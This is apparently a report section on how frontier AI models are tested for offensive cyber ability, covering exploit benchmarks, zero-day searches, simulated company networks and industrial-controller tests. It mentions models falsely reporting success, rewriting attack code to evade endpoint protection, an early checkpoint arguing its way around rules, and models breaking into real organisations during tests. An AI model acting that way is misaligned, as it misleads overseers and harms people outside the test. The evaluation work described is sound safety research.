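This avoids relying on an AI judge, which Lee and Brumley consider too unreliable for fine distinctions. But in an audit of 58 attempts, one of ExploitGym's AI judges agreed with the human reviewers on all of them and the other on 56. The second judge wrongly accepted two exploits, and it alone judged Mythos Preview's results, so the 157 may be slightly too high.

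In May 2026 Mythos Preview used 18 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run its own code. The publicly available models could usually reach the faulty code and often cause a crash, but only GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code, on one flaw and with its maker's own software around it. By the summer the strongest models were succeeding on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% without succeeding on any, so the score evidently includes credit for the earlier steps. Astra scored 100% in September, and ExploitBench too could no longer distinguish the best models. Even a perfect score doesn't show that a model can take over a computer through its browser, because Chrome has another protective barrier around V8 that the benchmark doesn't require the model to escape.

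### When the answers are already public

All three benchmarks use previously reported flaws, so a model may have read about them during training. Wang and colleagues tested for this in *CyberGym* by adding 139 more recent flaws and comparing the results, and they found no strong effect. For many *ExploitGym* tasks, no complete exploit is widely available to memorise, and the judge is supposed to reject copies of public ones. But some of the Linux tasks in *ExploitGym* come from a competition that supplied working exploits and detailed write-ups, so memorisation could have helped models more on those tasks.

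A more direct check is to remove the evidence and see whether the model still gets the answers. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did this with BOTS v1, a public exercise in which defenders investigate an intrusion. Some models scored highly without tools for searching the evidence, so they must have remembered or guessed many of the answers. The paper also found that refusals could be the main influence on GPT-5.6's and Claude Fable's scores on offensive tasks.

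Using only flaws reported after a model's training ended is a good safeguard, but it doesn't last, because a flaw that was new to a model tested in spring may be in the training data of one tested in autumn. This is why OpenAI needed newer V8 flaws to check Astra's score, even though ExploitBench was only months old.

How much contamination matters depends on what the test is meant to find out. Remembered answers would mislead a developer who wants to know whether a model can exploit unfamiliar flaws. They matter less to Tarn Valley Water, the invented utility, because if its gateway is missing a patch, an exploit that a model remembers will work as well as one it has just devised.

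### Unknown flaws in widely used software

A search for zero-days largely avoids the problem of memorisation, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. Anthropic ran such a search with Mythos Preview during about a month of internal testing, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*.

Anthropic reported thousands of zero-days, many of them ten or twenty years old. The oldest that Anthropic described had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The flaws differ widely in severity, according to a summary of the company's assessment on daily.dev. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, is far worse because it gives a stranger on the network full control without a password. The summary also lists a 16-year-old flaw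 in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, and chains of Linux flaws that turn an ordinary user into an administrator.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* pointed out that people had not checked most of the model's thousands of findings. The model's own severity ratings would have put the wrong ones first in line for checking. The number of flaws found also varied widely between programs. SecurityWeek headlines credit the model with 271 in Firefox and one in curl, a common data-transfer tool.

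In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic say they were most concerned that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the parts of an exploit and combine those parts into a complete attack. This worried them more than the number of flaws. In one test, models made five attempts to exploit each of 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts, and Opus 4.6 in two. Help Net Security noted that this was easier than attacking Firefox as people use it, because every attempt began with a known crash and the test left out the browser's sandbox. Anthropic also designed and ran the test itself.

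XBOW, an outside company that makes AI agents for security testing, tested Mythos Preview (XBOW, 2026). It ran the model both inside Anthropic's coding tool and in its own agents, because the surrounding software and access to a live site can change the results considerably. It also compared the model's work on source code with its work on running systems.

SecurityWeek reports that XBOW found the model extremely powerful at reading source code for flaws and strong at reverse engineering. It was good but less impressive at confirming that an exploit worked. Its judgement was mixed, since it could take instructions too literally and tended to overstate how much a finding mattered in practice. XBOW's assessment supports Anthropic's claim about finding flaws better than it supports a count of thousands of serious flaws.

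Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* makes a similar point from the defender's side. The security company had 11 experts work with the model for a month. They got many findings but still needed human expertise to use them to reduce risk. Both firms sell security services, so they have some interest in saying that the model can't do the job alone. But a small utility with no security specialist would have little use for a long list of unconfirmed flaws.

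### Pressure to patch

Tarn Valley may have more to fear from flaws that already have a patch than from the zero-days that got most of the attention. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that flaws with an available patch are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because an attacker can use the patch to find the mistake.

Suppose that Tarn Valley updates its gateway every 30 days and that patches come out on random days in between. If attackers need 20 days to turn a patch into an exploit, the gateway is exposed for under two days per patch on average. If a model cuts the 20 days to one, the average rises to 14 days. Weekly updates would then lower it to about two and a half days. These figures are invented, but they show why faster exploit writing can hurt an operator that updates as often as it did before.

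On 1 December 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours and expose less equipment to the internet, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported. Reducing exposure also gives some protection against zero-days.

A benchmark score can't be converted into the chance of a break-in at Tarn Valley. CyberGym covers memory errors in open-source programs, ExploitBench covers one part of a browser, and even the broader ExploitGym leaves out Windows and phones. These tests also give the model the source code, which a gateway's manufacturer may keep secret. An attacker would then have to work from the finished program, which is harder, although XBOW's results suggest that Mythos Preview is good at that too.

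The tests also stop when the exploit works. At Tarn Valley, a working exploit would give a criminal only a foothold in the office network. In ExploitGym, the model doesn't have to spread to a second machine, and no security team is watching for it.

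## Simulated attacks on company networks

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can attempt a whole attack. Testers build it from virtual machines (complete computers that run as software) and set them up like a company's network, with staff accounts, servers and databases. They give the model a starting point and a goal. The model has to work out the rest, including which machines exist, which are worth attacking, and what to do when an approach fails.

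GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how much simulated attacks add to tests of separate tasks. It averaged 94% on Irregular's short network-attack challenges, close to GPT-6 Astra's 100%. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

### Counting the steps of an attack

A long attack magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose a model must complete the 32 steps of an attack in order and has the same chance p of completing each one. Its chance of completing the whole attack is p³². A model with a 95% chance at each step would finish about 19% of its attacks, and a model with a 99% chance would finish about 72%.

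In real attacks, some steps are far harder than others, and a model that fails at one can often try again or find another route. A cyber range therefore also tests how well a model recovers from its mistakes.

Testers usually record how far each attempt got as well as whether it succeeded. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones, the range on which AISI has published the most results, as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. Partial scores are useful while no model can finish, because a pass-or-fail test would give zero both to a model that completes 15 steps and to one that completes five.

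But the steps don't represent equal progress. Someone who has completed half the steps in an attack on Tarn Valley Water, the invented utility, might have several employees' passwords and still be far from reaching the engineer's workstation. Testers also need to know the route in advance to list its steps, which is easy if they built it themselves.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The network has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections), according to The Decoder. The model starts with access to the network but no login details, and its goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. This requires exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing passwords, moving from machine to machine and reverse engineering some software. The model works from a computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with standard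 hacking tools.

AISI's published results go back to GPT-4o, which had ten runs of up to 10 million tokens each. Newer models had up to 100 million tokens per run, so comparisons with the oldest models are fair only up to 10 million tokens.

In April 2026, AISI reported, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It did so in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps with no complete runs. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Much of its lead therefore came from the three complete runs.

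AISI then tested a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten runs. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten, although The Decoder had earlier reported two. In the simple 32-step calculation, the chance of completing each step only has to rise from about 96.3% to 98.4% for the chance of finishing to rise from three in ten to six in ten.

The improvement from three to six was probably real. Ten runs for each checkpoint are too few to rule out luck, but the later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, which no model had done before. Testers who see only an early checkpoint may therefore underestimate the model that customers get.

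AISI concluded from the first results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once it had access to the network. The Last Ones had no defenders and little defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also planted a route to the database, which guaranteed that a solution existed. A well-run company might have no such route, but Tarn Valley has at least one, because its gateway is unpatched and one workstation is connected to both networks.

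### Zero Energy

AISI built a series of harder ranges over the following months, in consultation with the NCSC. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the hardest of them, which took five months to design, build and secure. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and use a way through a carefully designed network where nobody has deliberately left one.

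The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the corporate, management and research parts of the company each have a separate installation of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Control of one installation shouldn't automatically give an attacker control of another.

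Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, which keeps their passwords off the laptops where staff open e-mail. The machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, so an intruder can't easily read or alter it. Endpoint protection software runs automatically, watching each machine and blocking suspicious activity.

AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research part of the company, but not how to do it. To prove it had control, a model had to recover the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password. The models started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, with no login details.

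| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault in the computing infrastructure, unrelated to the attack, stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs but could still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 80% would have about a 7% chance of the same result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's remark that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded in its failed runs with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

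The change in speed and cost may matter more to defenders than the number of solved runs. OpenAI released the two Astra models about 11 weeks apart, and in that time the median attack became 2.8 times faster and 2.6 times cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI had allowed for the much easier Last Ones.

The state hacking team imagined earlier had enough specialists for about 25 attacks a year. Twenty-five attempts at $168 each would cost $4,200 in model use, and they could all run at once. Attacking a real network could cost more or less than attacking the simulated one, but the price would hardly deter a state or even a moderately successful criminal group.

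GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared this with the five months people had spent building the range, but as Thesis9 rightly objects, that doesn't show how long human attackers would need. The result still surprised AISI, whose chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer, as Constantin reported.

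### Attacks that nobody had written down

Models attacking a weak network can get a long way by trying known techniques until one succeeds. On Zero Energy, both Astra models investigated the well-protected services by forming hypotheses about how a service behaved, designing experiments to test them, and combining what they learned on different systems. When no existing tool did the job, they built one or repaired a broken one. The work drew on cryptography, communication protocols and the inner workings of operating systems. AISI had not seen models work this way on its earlier ranges.

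Defenders can prepare for a known technique by blocking it or writing an alarm for it. They may have no block or alarm for an attack that a model has just devised, although the attack will often include familiar actions, such as logging in to a server from an unusual machine.

This behaviour is also relevant to the Critical rating, because new kinds of attack on hardened targets are one of the two ways to meet OpenAI's threshold. AISI says the Zero Energy results support the rating on this point, but whether they do depends partly on how hardened the range was.

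### An unintended way in

AISI misconfigured a router when it set up the network, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside, Zorz reports. The models could then reach protected internal services, including the servers that check logins, without first taking over the company's outward-facing machines. According to Thesis9, AISI compares this to starting with a foothold but no login details.

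The results show that both models can go from a position inside the network to control of its research systems without being given a password, which the internal barriers were meant to prevent. They therefore don't show that either model can break into a company like this from the internet.

Attackers can get such a position in other ways. The low-skilled attacker of February 2026 used stolen passwords. An attacker may also use access that someone else has already gained. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a case in which one AI model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made against the same target.

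The router mistake does more to weaken the claim that Zero Energy was a hardened target. AISI had accidentally left part of an attack route open, though it hadn't planted one. Real companies make such mistakes too, so a model that can exploit them is dangerous. But AISI's support for OpenAI's rating on the Critical threshold would be stronger if the models also succeeded with the router set up correctly. In the next version, AISI plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside.

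Zero Energy also lacked some protections that a careful company would have. AISI turned off Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets isolated from the rest of a Windows machine, because it and related features didn't work well on simulated computers. The range's software updates dated from before September 2026, so it was more than two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A fully updated network with Credential Guard running would probably have been harder to attack, but nobody has measured by how much.

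### A small network without people

The range is smaller than most company networks and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on outside cloud services for logins, storage and security tools. Zero Energy also has no staff, so a model can't trick an employee into giving away a password, and it has none of the forgotten old systems that build up in a real company.

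These differences make an attack easier in some ways and harder in others. A larger network offers more weak points but takes longer to search. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2026) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, about 400 times as many as in The Last Ones. A model that copes well with 20 machines might lose track of its findings on a network of 8,000, or it might find an easy way in within minutes.

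The goal was also narrow. A run ended once the model had the administrator's scrambled password, so the model didn't have to steal the research, lock the company's files or keep its access for months. Someone with full administrative control could probably do the first two quickly, but staying hidden for months takes different skills.

### What switching off the safeguards changes

AISI tested all three models without their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it had released the model with tighter limits on high-risk hacking help and extra checks on anyone who wants broader access.

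The results show that the model has the ability, which matters if someone steals the model or gets past its refusals. But a long attack gives the safeguards many chances to intervene, because filters that miss one suspicious request may catch one of the hundreds that follow. The Zero Energy runs don't measure how often the safeguards would intervene in a 15-hour attack.

In other respects the test may understate the danger. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. The models worked alone in the test, and a skilled attacker who stepped in whenever a model got stuck might have finished much sooner.

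### An open set of ranges

Outside researchers can't easily check results from The Last Ones because it isn't an open benchmark. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University in China, offers an alternative. Its simulated networks and testing software are public, so anyone can repeat the tests with a new model.

AgentCyberRange splits an attack into two parts. In the web part, a model gets the address of a real web application and has to find its flaws from outside, including those on pages with no visible link. The 15 applications contain 110 flaws, some of them zero-days. In the network part, the model gets the address of an entry point and has to spread through a network that resembles a company's. The eight networks contain 156 internal machines, an average of about 20 each, close to the size of The Last Ones.

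The researchers limited which machines can reach each other, so a model must often take over one machine to get to the next. They also included services with no flaw, since most machines in a real company aren't easy targets. A separate program counts a success only if it finds evidence on the attacked systems, because models' reports of success are sometimes false.

GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, did best of the six systems tested. It solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more specific hints, those scores rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. The most detailed network hints name specific flaws to exploit, but GPT-5.5 still failed more than half of the tasks, so finding the flaws was only part of its difficulty.

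Liu and colleagues observed that the systems missed hidden parts of applications, produced different results from one run to the next, and failed in attacks that needed several steps. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had put in the benchmark, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images with AI.

These results are consistent with AISI's for the models of spring 2026, which often got far into a network but completed the whole attack only some of the time. They can't confirm the Zero Energy results, because the researchers ran their tests before OpenAI released either Astra model. Running the Astra models on AgentCyberRange would be a useful independent check for now, but its networks are public, so later models may be trained on write-ups of how to beat them.

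### When someone is watching

Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team or AI system to respond to the attack. For a bank, this is probably the most important difference between the range and its own network, where staff could disconnect a suspicious machine, cancel a stolen password or call in specialists during the attack. AISI's results can't show whether the models would have avoided detection or kept their access once someone tried to remove them.

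In these tests, a set of good automatic defences, with the gaps described above, didn't stop either Astra model. This result applies most directly to organisations where nobody is monitoring the network. If an attack of median length began at Tarn Valley at six on a Friday evening, GPT-6.2 Astra would finish at about half past nine on Saturday morning. The slower GPT-6 Astra would finish by Sunday lunchtime, still before the utility's one IT employee came back to work.

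The models' behaviour is also hard to interpret without defenders. On The Last Ones, a model had no reason to avoid setting off alarms, since they had no consequences. A model that set off many obvious alarms might be bad at hiding, or it might not have tried to hide. Telling it that an alarm would end the attempt could make it slower and more careful.

A few tests have begun to measure this. Some of the networks in AgentCyberRange contain honeypots, which are decoy machines that legitimate users have no reason to touch, and others run protective software. The systems that Liu and colleagues tested set off honeypots and left warning signs, but they also rewrote their attack code to get past the protection on individual machines. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had a similarly mixed result, scoring 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges. These results suggest that an alert team would often have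 signs of an attack to notice, but they come from short challenges and older models.

RAND concludes that tests of hacking ability should include active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes one way to do this, with AI agents on both sides. The researchers first test five frontier models as attackers on commercial training networks without active defenders. They then run an attacker on another network with and without AI defenders. Because the network stays the same, they can attribute a change in the attacker's success to the defenders rather than to the network's layout.

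The defenders follow several strategies of increasing sophistication. In the simplest, they guard a chokepoint, a place in the network that the attacker has to pass through. In another, each machine has its own defender. The design also includes scenarios from a company that supplies training ranges to armed forces and governments. These scenarios are unpublished, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

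An AI defender can respond within seconds at any hour, unlike most human teams, but it may miss things that an experienced analyst would catch. The result of such a test therefore depends on the quality of both the defender and the attacker, so a bank would learn most from a test with defenders like its own.

In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy added automatic protection but no responders. Once a range has responders, testers can compare how long the attack takes with how long the defenders take to detect and stop it. If an attack takes the median 15 hours, a team that investigates every serious alarm within an hour would have plenty of time, provided the attack triggers an alarm early enough.

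## Tests on industrial control systems

The Zero Energy range has no plant attached to it. A model that took over Tarn Valley Water, the fictional utility, as thoroughly as the Astra models took over Zero Energy could read staff e-mail and lock the billing system, but the pumps would keep running. To harm the water supply, the model would also have to get into a second network, use unfamiliar protocols, and know what to change there.

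### From the office to the pumps

Many industrial sites arrange their networks in layers, following the Purdue model. *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems* (Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues, 2026) describes layers that run from field devices and controllers up to office and outside services, with restricted connections between them. Tarn Valley's engineer has undone much of this separation by connecting one workstation to both networks.

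An attacker who gets through then has to communicate with the programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Many PLCs use their maker's own protocol, the rules by which machines exchange messages. The same pump command can be a named variable on one PLC and a numbered memory slot on another. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists proprietary protocols among the reasons industrial systems are hard to attack.

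The controller may also undo the attacker's change. It repeatedly reads its sensors, calculates commands and sends them to the equipment. Suppose Tarn Valley's controller stops a pump whenever the storage tank is 90% full. If an attacker switches the pump back on, the controller will stop it again almost at once. To overfill the tank, the attacker has to change something the controller relies on, such as the 90% limit or the level reading. Even then, a float switch that works independently of the controller might cut the pump's power, so the attacker has to know about such safety systems too.

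An attacker without this knowledge can still disrupt an industrial system. Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that these systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range. The newest models were the first to complete any steps reliably, but they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and the best run completed three.

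A model can fail to complete Cooling Tower without being bad at attacking operational technology (OT), because the range also has IT sections, and a model that gets stuck on them may never reach the part that tests attacks on the plant. Mythos Preview failed to complete the range in April 2026 because it got stuck on IT sections, and AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show weakness at OT.

AISI reported in May that the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. It evidently had enough OT skill for this range, but it may not have had more than the April version, since better IT skills alone could have got it past the point where the earlier one stopped. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. As on The Last Ones, nobody was defending the network.

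The Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy, so they could presumably get through the IT sections that stopped Mythos Preview in April. However, that success does not indicate what they would do at the plant.

### Rehearsing attacks on a water plant

In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, had Claude Sonnet 4 attack a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant to help defenders practise. PNNL runs the simulation on behalf of CISA. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* calls this adversary emulation, which means copying a particular attacker or attack to find where defences are weak and what they fail to detect. Defenders can then improve the defences and repeat the attack to see whether the changes worked.

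PNNL built a scaffold that turned plain-language instructions into chains of attack steps, with ready-made tools for some steps. PNNL estimated that this cut the time to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours. If other organizations see similar time savings, a utility with access to a suitable simulation could repeat an attack rehearsal whenever it changed its firewall, rather than once every year or two.

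In one run, a ready-made tool failed to get past User Account Control, a Windows feature that limits what programs may change. Claude noticed the failure and switched to another known technique. This was resourceful, but it showed IT skill rather than knowledge of industrial control systems. The researchers had also supplied the plan and many of the tools, so the experiment shows how much time a model can save experts, but not whether a novice could have used the model to attack the plant.

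### Real controllers, simulated processes

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave models a network connection to a real controller, with no office network involved, and asked them to force a physical process into a harmful state. The four controllers, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, each ran four simulated processes in turn: filling a tank, heating, a combination of the two, and balancing four connected tanks. The simulation sent sensor readings to the controller and responded to its commands, so the models could see the effects of their changes without breaking any equipment.

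A model received the controller's address, a description of the process, the goal and some live readings. It had to work out the protocol, find the places in the controller's memory that affected the process, and choose what to write there. It had an hour and 100 actions, and succeeded only if it held the process in the target state for 30 seconds. The researchers had already reached every goal with a script that used inside knowledge, so all the tasks were possible.

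Five models made 48 attempts each.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it |
| --- | --- |
| Found the controller's service | 191 of 240 |
| Read valid data from it | 142 |
| Changed some data | 141 |
| Changed data that affects the process | 137 |
| Held a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the target state for 30 seconds | 75 |

GPT-5.5 accounted for 38 of the 75 successes, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash (15), Kimi K2.7 (9), Sonnet 5 (8) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (5). The researchers counted refusals as failures, so some of the low scores may not be due entirely to a lack of ability.

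Unfamiliar protocols stopped 98 attempts before the model could read any data, nearly all of them on two controllers. On the Beckhoff controller, every attempt found the service, but only 12 of 60 got valid data from it. On the Mitsubishi controller, only 12 of 60 attempts found the service. When the researchers replaced the real controllers with a software controller that used a single common protocol, all 60 attempts got as far as changing the process.

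A further 62 attempts changed the right data but didn't hold the target state. In the heating task, for example, the temperature had to stay above 130°C, but a safety trip above 135°C forced the system to cool. The four-tank task was the hardest, because changing the level in one tank affected the others. When Zhou and colleagues gave the models extra process readings in 90 matched attempts on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, the success rate after a relevant change rose from 44% to 64%. An attacker who can see the operators' screens may get the same advantage.

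The benchmark's term for success, "impact", is too strong for some of the tasks. In the single-tank task, a model succeeded by keeping the tank more than 85% full for 30 seconds, although the controller's own protection didn't start until 90%. An operator might not consider this an emergency. The study didn't test for equipment damage or include an operator who could respond. The protections were part of the controller's program, so the results don't show whether a model could defeat an independent safety system like Tarn Valley's float switch.

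### Attack plans and moving equipment

Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested only planning. According to Sabin, it gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective. In 2,520 attempts at complete plans, three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time, less than the best foreign open-weight model's 36.2%. The best American open-weight model scored 5.2%.

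Refusals might explain why some frontier models scored so badly, but Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't check. Its simple scaffold may also have lowered their scores. However, a 90% planning score probably overstates how often an attack would work, because a good plan can fail in practice. In PLCBench, 45% of the attempts that changed the right data still missed the goal.

The consulting firm Booz Allen let models act on equipment in an isolated OT laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and adapted when something blocked them. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. At Tarn Valley, that route would run from the gateway to the plant. Moving equipment is stronger evidence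 than writing a plan, but it doesn't show that a model could cause damage, since operators move equipment all day without damaging it. The hard part for an attacker is choosing a movement that does harm and that the plant's protections won't stop.

In *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, Jones (2026) reports on another test, in which Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking a type of controller that water utilities use. PLCBench, by contrast, measured what models could do alone.

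### Is process knowledge still the main barrier?

Many industrial-security specialists would expect a model to reach the controllers but be unable to work out which commands would do damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* bases this argument on about forty attacks that the security company Kaspersky collected for the second quarter of 2026. Sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but few attackers know enough engineering to choose one that will wreck the machinery.

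At an Israeli food producer, an intruder fixed two refrigeration valves open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, was apparently meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure. It had a working routine for spreading on USB sticks, but the function that should have changed the chlorine only added text to a file. A mistake elsewhere in the code made the malware delete itself before it reached that function.

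PLCBench allows a rough check of this argument. If process knowledge is the main barrier, models should often fail after they have changed the right data. Four of the five models did. Together they changed data that affected the process in 97 attempts and reached the goal in 37 of those (38%). But GPT-5.5 reached the goal in 38 of the 40 attempts in which it changed such data. Eight of its ten failures came before that point, mostly because it couldn't communicate with the controller. The protocols that specialists consider easy were therefore a bigger obstacle than the process for the strongest model tested.

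This is a serious problem for the argument but doesn't refute it. The simulated processes were small, and the researchers described them to the models. The models could also learn by trial and error, because they could see the result of changing a value soon afterwards. At Tarn Valley, a change to the chlorine dose might take hours to show up at the far end of the pipes. An attacker who needed a dozen attempts would probably set off an alarm or prompt a customer complaint before finding the right setting. A large chemical plant, with many controllers that affect one another, would be even harder to attack.

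Zhou and colleagues say that missing knowledge about a target slows attackers less than it used to, and their results support this for simple processes. The criminal in the earlier hypothetical example needed 60 days to learn how Tarn Valley's plant worked. A model that can work out in under an hour how a tank and a pump behave would remove part of that delay, but perhaps not the time spent learning how the whole plant behaves. CSET had expected the use of machine learning to model industrial processes to help advanced attackers but not less skilled ones. That looks less certain now that an AI model can do some of the modelling itself.

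Attackers are also trying to get this knowledge in other ways. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* cites a finding by Dragos, an industrial-security company, that intruders began mapping the control loops of critical infrastructure in 2025. US agencies warned in August 2026 of AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens S7 controllers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The Siemens controller in PLCBench is an S7, and all 60 attempts on it got valid data. In an intrusion at a Mexican water utility, a model pointed out the industrial gateway to an attacker who had been looking for data to steal.

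The need for process knowledge therefore probably still protects complicated plants from attackers who have no engineers. It protects a small utility with a few tanks and pumps much less, especially if the controllers use a common protocol and the utility's screens show an intruder what each change does.

### What nobody has published

Only about half a dozen tests of AI models on industrial systems seem to be public, and just one, PLCBench, reports its results stage by stage. Developers' system cards add little, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes no test against a plant controller.

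More testing has taken place in private. Dragos' *Frontier AI in OT Defense* mentions the company's non-public work with frontier AI developers, and CAISI can test models in classified settings. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an attack that works on a controller that can't be patched could keep working for years. Zhou and colleagues are also withholding the exact commands that succeeded. But a utility manager can't use a result in planning if only a developer and its contractor have seen it.

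The public tests also cover few sectors. The water sector has the most evidence, which comes from PNNL's simulated treatment plant and the tests on controllers that utilities use. For nuclear power, Rodiles Delgado and colleagues have built a simulated fleet of small reactors, but they use it to develop AI agents that help defenders find and fix flaws, not to measure how well a model can attack. None of the tests with a detailed public design covers electricity transmission, railway signals, air traffic control or hospital equipment. A hospital can learn from AISI's ranges how a model might reach its patient records, but it has no comparable evidence about ventilators or infusion pumps.

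## How test conditions change the results, and accidents during tests

A model's test score depends partly on how much text the tester lets it use, what software surrounds it, which safeguards stay on and how many attempts it gets. In the summer of 2026, some of these testing choices led models to break into real organisations during tests.

### Ten times the tokens

On a cyber range, a model reads the output of each command before it writes the next one, and the attempt ends when the token budget runs out. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same number of steps to average progress on AISI's ranges. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

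Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with 10 million tokens. A 59% gain from using ten times as many tokens would bring it to 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI reported for it in April. With 10 million tokens, 18 months of model development, from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, had added 8.1 steps. The tenfold increase in tokens therefore added about 70% as much progress as those 18 months, and an attacker needs only money to buy the extra tokens, not more technical skill.

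Testers still have a reason to use low token caps. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its time horizons because, without it, the newest models solve so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon. It accepts scores it knows are too low so that it can compare models released years apart. But newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low cap understates their lead over older models.

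The token cap can change within one publication. In its evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt when comparing puzzle scores over time, but 50 million when comparing recent models on the harder puzzles. Differences between scores in the two charts may therefore partly reflect the different caps.

### Other settings that move a score

AISI says its simple scaffold also lowers scores. The information a tester gives the model can affect scores even more. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) cites an older experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws when it had their descriptions and 7% when it didn't.

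The checkpoint tested affects both a model's skill and its conduct. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview was better at hacking. Anthropic also measured how readily Claude Opus 5 argued its way around a rule, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The average score fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to 1.7 near the end. An outside tester with an early checkpoint may therefore see a model that is less skilled than the released one but worse behaved.

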